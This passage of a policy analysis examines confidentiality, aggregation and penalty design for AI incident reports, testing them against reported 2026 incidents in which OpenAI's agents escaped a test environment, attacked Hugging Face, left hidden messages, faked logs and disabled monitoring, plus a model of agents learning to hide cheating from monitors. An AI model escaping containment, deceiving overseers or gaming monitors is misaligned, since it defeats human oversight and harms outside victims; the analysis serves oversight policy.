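Both clauses cover only government bodies, but the victim of an AI incident may be a private hospital or a software company. SB 53 does not stop Cal OES from writing its own warning, because the exemption only lets the agency withhold a report. But the law does not require a warning, and an official who fears a trade-secret lawsuit might wait for the company's permission.

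American consumer-safety law shows the danger of delaying disclosure. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) from releasing product information that would let the public readily identify the manufacturer. The CPSC must normally send the information to the company first, allow 15 days for comments, and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. If the company still objects that the information is inaccurate, the agency must give further notice before releasing it, and the company can sue.

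A stricter rule covers the hazard reports that companies must file. The CPSC generally cannot release them unless the company agrees, the agency has started or settled a formal case, or it publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure. In *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), a dispute over accidents with television sets, the Supreme Court held that section 6(b) also applies to FOIA requests.

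Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, in 2009. On May 31, 2018, the CPSC warned that babies had died after rolling over in inclined sleepers, but it didn't name any brands or say how many babies had died. The first warning to name the Rock 'n Play came on April 5, 2019, and mentioned ten deaths since 2015. Three days later, *Consumer Reports* linked the product to at least 32 deaths since 2009. The CPSC had mistakenly left manufacturers' names in the data the magazine used.

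Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers on April 12, 2019. When the company and the CPSC announced the recall again in January 2023, the number of reported deaths had reached about 100, including at least eight after the first recall. Fisher-Price said it could not confirm the circumstances of some of the deaths, or that its product was involved in all of them.

Section 6(b) explains only part of the delay. The CPSC could have published a finding, and Fisher-Price could have withdrawn the sleeper at any time. But the law made a warning much easier to issue if it didn't name the product, and parents who read such a warning could not tell which sleepers it covered. A hospital would find a warning about "some AI coding agents" equally hard to act on.

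A company should still have a chance to correct mistakes in a warning, since it knows its product best and a false alarm can do harm. It should have hours rather than weeks to comment when people are in danger, and it should not be able to block the warning.

Congress later made an exception to section 6(b) for reports from consumers. Since 2011 the CPSC has run a public database where a report that names a product usually appears ten working days after the manufacturer receives it, along with any comments from the company. An AI agency could publish reports from the public in the same way, after removing medical and other personal details.

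### Annual reports when there are few companies

Cal OES must send its first annual report on incidents to the Legislature and the governor by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the report's entry in the state's register of agency reports, showed no filing date, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* did not list the report. Cal OES does not appear to have released it early since then. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish the report, but anyone can request a copy because the exemption for filings does not cover it.

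The report will cover only incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed", so a backlog of unreviewed reports, including those from the public, would make the year look safer than it was. A drafter should require the agency to also state how many reports it received. New York's annual report can also include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so the office could describe a pattern in the risk summaries.

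Both states require the incident data to be anonymous and aggregated. Statistical agencies often protect anonymity by hiding small counts, but this works badly for an industry with so few companies.

In a hypothetical year, seven large developers file nine incident reports. The agency counts the reports by type and quarter and hides every count below three. Only the counts in bold remain.

| Type of incident | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Year |
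|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights that led to injury | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control that led to injury | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Deception of the developer | 0 | 1 | **3** | 1 | **5** |
| All types | 1 | 2 | **4** | 2 | **9** |

Excluding totals, the agency has hidden 15 of the 16 numbers, which account for six of the nine incidents. A reader can't tell whether anyone stole model weights or a model injured anyone that year.

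The table still reveals too much. It shows four incidents in the third quarter, three of them deceptions, so a reader can work out that exactly one was of another type. To prevent this, the agency would also have to hide the quarter's total, which would leave three numbers in the whole table.

Suppose a newspaper reported in August that one company's AI system had run out of control and shut down a hospital's computers, injuring patients. A reader could match this story to the single incident and learn that the company filed a report. That does little harm by itself, because the accident was already public. But if the agency adds that every incident other than the deceptions involved a model in internal use, the reader also learns that the company has an internal model that can disable a hospital. Hiding the quarter's total would not prevent this, because a statement about every incident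 in a group applies to the one in the newspaper.

Developers can work out even more because they know what they filed. If one of them filed a single deception report in the third quarter, it knows that the other two came from its six rivals. If all three came from one company, the table would show that company's exact number of reports. A rule for small numbers should therefore allow a figure only if at least three developers contributed to it.

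New York's first annual report, due in 2028, will cover many of the same events as California's. If one state sorts them by quarter and the other by type, a reader can compare the two tables and work out some of what each leaves out. The states could avoid this by agreeing on one format.

The real numbers may be smaller than in the example. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and nobody can anonymise a table about one company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided a 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold. Cal OES's first report may contain few incidents or none. If there are none, Cal OES should still publish a total of zero, because legislators need to know if the threshold is too high.

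The causes of incidents are usually safer to publish than their dates, and more useful. A safety team could act immediately on learning that, in four of the year's five cases, the model had used an account with unnecessary permissions, but it would gain little from learning that three cases of deception occurred in the third quarter.

### Delayed accounts of single incidents

Some lessons require a fuller account of a single event, which an agency can publish once the danger has passed. Computer security has a similar custom, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately and the details usually become public only when a fix is available. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), a paper on how penalties affect AI systems in training, recommends this custom as a precedent for AI incidents but notes that a published fix can help attackers find the original flaw.

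An AI model might also read the account or be trained on it, so Hochberg would leave out details that could help a model evade monitoring tools. The public could learn that a tool had missed an attempt to switch off a log, but not which signs the tool looks for.

A drafter also has to choose when the account is due. A fixed date is easy to enforce but may arrive before the repair is finished. A deadline that depends on the repair gives the company a reason to say the repair is unfinished. One solution is to require publication 90 days after the repair or one year after the report, whichever comes first, and let the agency extend the period in writing for particular details.

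### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation has published accounts from confidential reports for half a century. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

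The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such errors in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA. Two analysts with experience in aviation screen the report within about three working days and can phone the author with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the author and keeps no copy. It sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others, publishes a monthly newsletter, and puts many reports, without names, in a public database. It has recently received around 100,000 reports a year.

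The FAA also offers limited immunity. It cannot use a report to NASA as evidence against the author, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a violation but will not fine the author or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the author reported to NASA within ten days
- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
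- the FAA has not found the author in violation in the previous five years.

AI companies can't expect the same anonymity. A pilot's report disappears among thousands of others, while seven developers know one another's products well.

The immunity would also cover less than it seems to, because the FAA's offer excludes accidents and three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. Aviation's approach suits near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. If California widens its definition to cover more near misses, that would be a good time to offer immunity for reporting them.

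California comes closest to aviation's arrangement because Cal OES cannot sue for penalties. Illinois is furthest from it because incident reports there go straight to the attorney general.

### How penalties can encourage concealment

Hochberg examines mathematically what happens when a penalty applies only to detected misconduct. He studies an AI agent in training, so any lesson for companies is an analogy.

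In his model, training rewards the agent for completing tasks, some of which are impossible. The agent does not always know which, and it assigns probability *w* to a task being impossible. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and hide it, or report that the task is impossible. Success earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task lowers the agent's payoff by *e*, cheating lowers it by *k*, and hiding the cheating lowers it by a further *c*. A monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and hidden cheating with a lower probability, *d*ₕ. If caught, the agent loses the reward.

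| Choice | Average payoff without a penalty | Average payoff with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*) | (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*) |
| Open cheating | 1 − *k* | 1 − *d*ₒ − *k* |
| Hidden cheating | 1 − *c* − *k* | 1 − *d*ₕ − *c* − *k* |
| Reporting the task as impossible | 0 | 0 |

The agent has no reason to hide its cheating unless there is a penalty. If there is one, hidden cheating leaves the agent better off than open cheating whenever *d*ₒ − *d*ₕ > *c*, that is, when hiding reduces the chance of detection by more than *c*, what the agent loses by hiding.

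Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of hidden cheating, and that *c* and *k* are both 0.1. Open cheating then yields a net reward of 0, and hidden cheating yields 0.6. Honest work on an impossible task also yields 0, so the agent learns to cheat and hide it. To prevent this, the monitor would have to catch more than 80% of hidden cheating.

The penalty works on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, because honest work earns more reward there. In Hochberg's example, the agent switches to hidden cheating when it thinks there is more than an 8% chance the task is impossible. The developer might not notice, because the monitor raises fewer alarms. In one simulation, its alarms fell about tenfold after the penalty, while a second monitor not used in training flagged six times as many cases as the first.

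A larger fine gives cheaters more reason to hide their cheating. It can still stop hidden cheating, but only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work. In Hochberg's example, the fine had to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

He considers two other remedies. A developer can fix the flaw that rewarded cheating, so the agent has nothing to hide, or reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. The reward for reporting has to be larger than the reward for hidden cheating, and the developer has to check some of the reports so that the agent does not give up on tasks it could solve. In simulations of a single neural network that handled every task, this second remedy often failed when the reward for reports and the penalty started together, but it worked in nearly all runs when the reward came first.

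The evidence from real models is mixed. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models lost reward if a detector found signs of deception. In 119 runs the detector's final score was low, which suggested honesty, but in 75 of those the model did much better on the test it could see than on the full set of tests, so a low score can be misleading. These large gaps were rarer in runs with heavier penalties, appearing in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and 13 of 90 with the heaviest one, so the data do not show that penalties made concealment worse.

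### Combining confidentiality, penalties and immunity

Unlike an AI agent, a company has lawyers, a reputation and employees who may report it, but it can face a similar choice about whether to report honestly. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, and an honest incident report may be the best evidence that it did.

A second hypothetical example puts figures on this choice. A developer discovers that a model has deceived its staff.

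- A report would cost $200,000 in staff time.
- It would reveal a possible breach of the framework, with an even chance of a $1 million penalty.
- If the public learned of the event, the company would lose $1 million in sales.
- If the company stayed silent, there would be a 20% chance that the state and the public found out anyway. It would then face the same possible penalty and lost sales, plus $1 million for failing to report.

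Discovery would cost the company $2.5 million on average, so the expected cost of staying silent is 20% of that, or $500,000. The cost of reporting depends on the law.

| Law | Expected cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Public report, no immunity | $1.7 million | Silence |
| Public report, with immunity for the breach | $1.2 million | Silence |
| Confidential report, no immunity | $700,000 | Silence |
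| Confidential report, with immunity for the breach | $200,000 | Reporting |

With these figures, neither confidentiality nor immunity alone makes reporting cheaper than silence. If the chance of discovery rose to 30%, silence would cost $750,000 on average, and a confidential report would be cheaper even without immunity. Illinois could raise that chance by having its auditors check whether companies reported every incident. Whistleblower protections also raise it.

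Immunity could let a careless company escape punishment by filing reports. Aviation's conditions partly address this, but a rule that allows one violation in five years suits a single pilot better than a company with thousands of employees. An AI law could instead refuse immunity for a second incident with the same cause. Immunity should also cover only the state's penalties, so that injured people can still sue.

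To apply that rule, the agency has to know whether the company removed the cause of the problem. Hochberg proposes that reports state how long the company took to detect the problem and trace its source, whether the repair penalised the behaviour or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result. These are mostly facts, so a developer would have trouble arguing that it was being compelled to state opinions.

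Four more paragraphs could extend the model clause:

> (k) The agency may send any report or summary to a public body that needs it to protect the public or enforce the law, if that body agrees in writing to keep it confidential. In an emergency, the agency may send it before the body agrees. (l) The agency must promptly warn anyone it believes a reported incident has put in danger, and may name the developer and the model. It may wait up to 24 hours for the developer's comments if the delay would not increase the danger. (m) Each year the agency must publish the number of reports and summaries it received and reviewed, the main causes of incidents, and the action it took. It may publish a more detailed count only if at least three developers contributed to it. (n) If a developer discloses a breach of a framework in a timely and accurate incident report, the state may not seek a penalty for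 that breach unless it was deliberate or reckless, the incident caused death or serious injury, or the incident repeated an earlier one with the same cause.

Paragraph (m) would make the agency publish its total even in a year with one report, when readers might guess which company filed it. A legislature that considers this too revealing could let the agency report "fewer than three", but readers then couldn't tell a year with one or two reports from a year with none.

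## Testing the design against the OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 had been in force for six months. Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, so most of what the public knows about it comes from the two companies, outside researchers and a lawsuit.

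### What people learned, and when

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The test environment was supposed to have no route to the internet except through one internal service that fetched software. The models got out through that service and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks they were trying to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

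The table lists the main disclosures. It also draws on Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and on the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What people learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions in a matter of hours |
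| July 20 | OpenAI | In a separate incident, an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models had attacked Hugging Face |
| August 10 | Cal OES | In its view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups | About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 had joined the attack |
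| November 16 | California's Attorney General | OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to his complaint |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities may not have included Cal OES, which did not think the attack was reportable. OpenAI did disclose the events to the European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union, as Herbosch reported in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026).

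OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face revealed the attack. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, so the law would probably not have produced an earlier report. It could have done so if the deadline ran from the first warning signs, because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, which it limited to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, their report covers the agents' behaviour much more fully than the company's.

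Other incidents became public in the same irregular way. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Under the statute, an event is a critical safety incident if it meets any one of the definition's four parts.

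| Part of the definition | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights that leads to death or injury | Nobody has reported an injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The attack did harm, but the known damage is far below $1 billion | Probably not |
| Loss of control that leads to death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody has reported an injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

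The provision on catastrophic risk may not require actual damage of $1 billion, as an earlier section explains. But a regulator would still have to show that this attack could foreseeably have caused a catastrophe. That would be hard if the agents attacked only to get the answers to a test.

The provision on deception is the weakest point in the state's position. SB 53's exclusion covers deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking and had not asked the agents to fake their own logs or hide messages from its staff, let alone to do so while attacking another company.

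OpenAI could still make two good arguments. The first is that the agents were cheating on a test rather than trying to subvert OpenAI's controls. The second is that the event did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the company had removed safeguards that its released products have. A regulator would answer that hundreds of agents had just escaped, worked together and attacked an outside company without their developer noticing, and that the same conduct against a hospital or a power grid could be catastrophic.

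Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs. Cal OES may have decided that the deception provision did not apply before it had the best evidence to the contrary. SB 53 gave the agency no express power to ask OpenAI for the logs.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the attack would raise the same question there. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) calls those states' laws stronger than California's, which is true of the deadlines and maximum penalties but not of the definition. Neither law was in force in July. If they had been, and the deception provision had applied, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report from the time it learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. A dispute would then probably have been about what its staff understood in May and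 June. In Illinois the report would also have gone straight to the attorney general, who would not have needed a subpoena to get a first account.

### Why the attack was reportable in Europe

Herbosch concludes that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

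- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, so a break-in at one company can count if it seriously harms the company's property or exposes personal data that EU law protects.

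The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, expressly including cyberattacks. The report should identify the model and describe the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California requires four short items and no follow-up.

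Some future incidents may also fall outside European reporting requirements, because the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. According to OpenAI, the models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. If the unreleased model had been the only one to escape, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. It might have been able to argue this even in July, because the Attorney General describes the agents as running on "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models.

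The AI Act requires the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, to respect the confidentiality of what it obtains, especially trade secrets. SB 53 imposes no comparable duty on the officials who receive incident reports. But the EU, unlike California, has no categorical exemption for AI incident reports. Anyone living in the EU can request a Commission document, and the Commission can refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A European journalist who asked for OpenAI's report would probably not get all of it, but could argue that the public interest justified its release, an argument not available to a Californian journalist.

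### The Attorney General's investigation

California Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the attack, as Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). By early October he had revealed that his office had served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. A subpoena goes directly to the company, so SB 53's exemption from the public-records law does not limit it.

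Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He alleges that the company:

- knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers
- broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it monitored its models and tested them securely
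- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The complaint also describes an incident in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and others involving databases of widely used code and foreign government databases containing health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, and some cases may have stayed inside OpenAI's own network, so the figure should not be read as 80 attacks on other organisations.

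Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages contained only high-level descriptions of selected incidents.

The complaint's title page cites two California statutes. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. The second lets the state act against a public nuisance, which usually means something that endangers or obstructs a whole community, such as a polluted river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing models is a nuisance because it puts infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI,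 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the conduct.

SB 53 does not appear on the suit's title page. A claim that OpenAI had failed to report the attack would have been awkward for the state, since Cal OES had already testified that no report was due. The suit is still in some tension with that testimony. Bonta argues that almost any product that relies on a computer or the internet could be at risk if OpenAI loses control again. A regulator would need a very similar argument to show that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

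OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the incidents. He cited its technical reports, the independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

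OpenAI has published more than SB 53 required, as Cal OES reads the law. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both disclosures in his complaint. Other companies may publish fewer such posts if they expect lawsuits to quote them.

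### Why officials knew so little

If officials did not know about the incidents, the law may not have required a report, the reports may have left out important information, or a secrecy rule may have kept the reports from people who could have used them. Each problem has a different remedy, so a drafter should look for evidence of all three.

The best-supported criticism of the law is that it required too few reports. Cal OES told legislators that the largest known incident of the year fell below the reporting threshold. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the hijacking of the German website or the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. If OpenAI's count is right, the state learned of more than 80 losses of control through a subpoena rather than through the reporting system it had set up for such events.

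There is less evidence about thin reports, because the public has not seen any. If OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face, it could have met SB 53's requirements with a date and a few sentences. It would not have had to tell Cal OES how many agents took part, that they had faked their logs, or that its staff had noticed irregular activity in May. Follow-up questions might not have helped much, since Bonta alleges that even subpoenas produced only general descriptions. A wider trigger would therefore give Cal OES more reports but might leave it with little idea of what had happened.

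SB 53's exemption prevents outsiders from finding out whether the rest of the system worked. It did not hide the attack, which both companies announced within a week, or stop Bonta from questioning OpenAI.

Two internal-use risk summaries from OpenAI would have been due in the first half of 2026, unless it had chosen a different schedule. If OpenAI warned Cal OES in those summaries that agents might escape during testing, Cal OES may not have acted on the warning. If OpenAI did not mention the danger, it may have missed it, seen it and left it out, or decided that a test does not count as "internal use", which SB 53 does not define. These possibilities involve failures by different people, and the public cannot tell which one is true, or whether OpenAI filed the summaries at all.

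The October disclosure about monitoring raises the same problem. Agents that disable monitoring during ordinary work come much closer to meeting SB 53's provision on deception than agents in a hacking test do. OpenAI might have had to report this incident, depending on whether the agents used deception and how much danger their behaviour showed. Any report it did file is exempt from public-records law.

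Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". SB 53 does not make the existence of a filing secret, so Cal OES could have removed some of that doubt by stating how many summaries it had received and from which companies.

A broader trigger would make these questions more important. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report every loss of control, Cal OES might have received dozens of confidential reports before July and known about the danger long before Hugging Face did. But the law would not have required the agency to warn anyone.

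### Proposals to change the reporting rules

On August 21, a month after announcing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed an earlier safety bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web, the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

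The proposal would fix the most obvious fault in the current trigger by no longer requiring a death or injury. The word "could" might also cover failed attempts. But the definition protects only outsiders and their confidential information. It would not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own systems, and it might not cover the hijacking of a public website that held no secrets.

The published summary of the request is about monitoring and does not mention confidentiality. If the Legislature added these events to the definition of a critical safety incident, SB 53's exemption would automatically cover the reports. If it created a separate category of "potential serious incidents", it would also have to amend the exemption, or the new reports would be ordinary public records.

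Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI can advertise the power of its unreleased models and then take credit for slowing them down. Both views can be true, and neither affects whether the amendment is good. California's legislative session was almost over when OpenAI published its request, and in September the governor was still asking for recommendations on adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition.

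On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. California already requires companies to reveal data breaches, but KQED points out that no such public duty applies to a developer whose model escapes its control. Requiring the developer to notify the victim directly would be a modest addition to confidential filing. The victim needs to know whose system attacked it to find out what the attacker took, and the developer can tell it without making the full report public.

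Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law but did not think the work was finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

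Wiener's claim is plausible. SB 1047's final text defined an incident to include, among other events, a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the harm never happened. OpenAI could still have disputed whether its agents had increased that risk, much as it could under SB 53's provision on deception. But under SB 1047 the report would have gone to the Attorney General, and the required annual outside audits might have given the state another way to learn of the incidents. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

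The most recent proposals come from the Governor of California, who released recommendations on November 18 to expand incident reporting and require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. Testing during development would matter most for incidents like OpenAI's, because an independent tester might notice an escape that the company had missed or chosen not to report.

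The announcement does not specify which new events companies would have to report or whether their reports would stay confidential. Legislators will have to settle both questions, and they may not have long to do so. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), and some safety groups want Newsom to act before then.

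### A trigger that fits the incidents

Three further paragraphs of the model clause could cover the incidents of 2026:

> (o) A frontier developer must report any event in which a model gained unauthorised access to another person's computer system, or to a system that the developer uses to control or monitor its models. It must do so within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the event happened, and must notify the owner of any outside system at the same time. This paragraph does not apply to a test designed to elicit such behaviour if the model stayed inside the test environment.
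>
> (p) Each summary must list every other event in which a model left its assigned environment or avoided a control since the last summary.
>
> (q) Within 60 days of a report under paragraph (o), the developer must file a second report giving the sequence of events, the cause, the systems affected, any earlier warning signs and the repair.

The table applies this wording, SB 53 and OpenAI's proposal to five of the events described above.

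| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's August proposal | Paragraphs (o) and (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Report within 72 hours |
| Hijacking of a German website | Probably not | Only if it put confidential information at risk | Report within 72 hours |
| Agents gain administrator access inside OpenAI | Only if they used deception and showed increased catastrophic risk | No | Report within 72 hours if the systems controlled or monitored models; otherwise list in the next summary |
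| Agents at work disable monitoring | Only if they used deception and showed increased catastrophic risk | No | Report within 72 hours |
| Model escapes and posts on GitHub | Probably not | Probably not | List in the next summary |

Paragraph (a) of the model clause would keep all of these filings confidential. The duty to notify victims would not conflict with it, since the victim would receive a notice rather than a copy of the report.

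The drawback is a heavier workload for the agency. If OpenAI alone filed 80 full reports in a year, and each took ten working days to review, as the previous section assumed, the agency would need between three and four people to review them. Listing minor escapes in the quarterly summaries instead would reduce that number and still let a reviewer notice that a company's models were escaping every few days.
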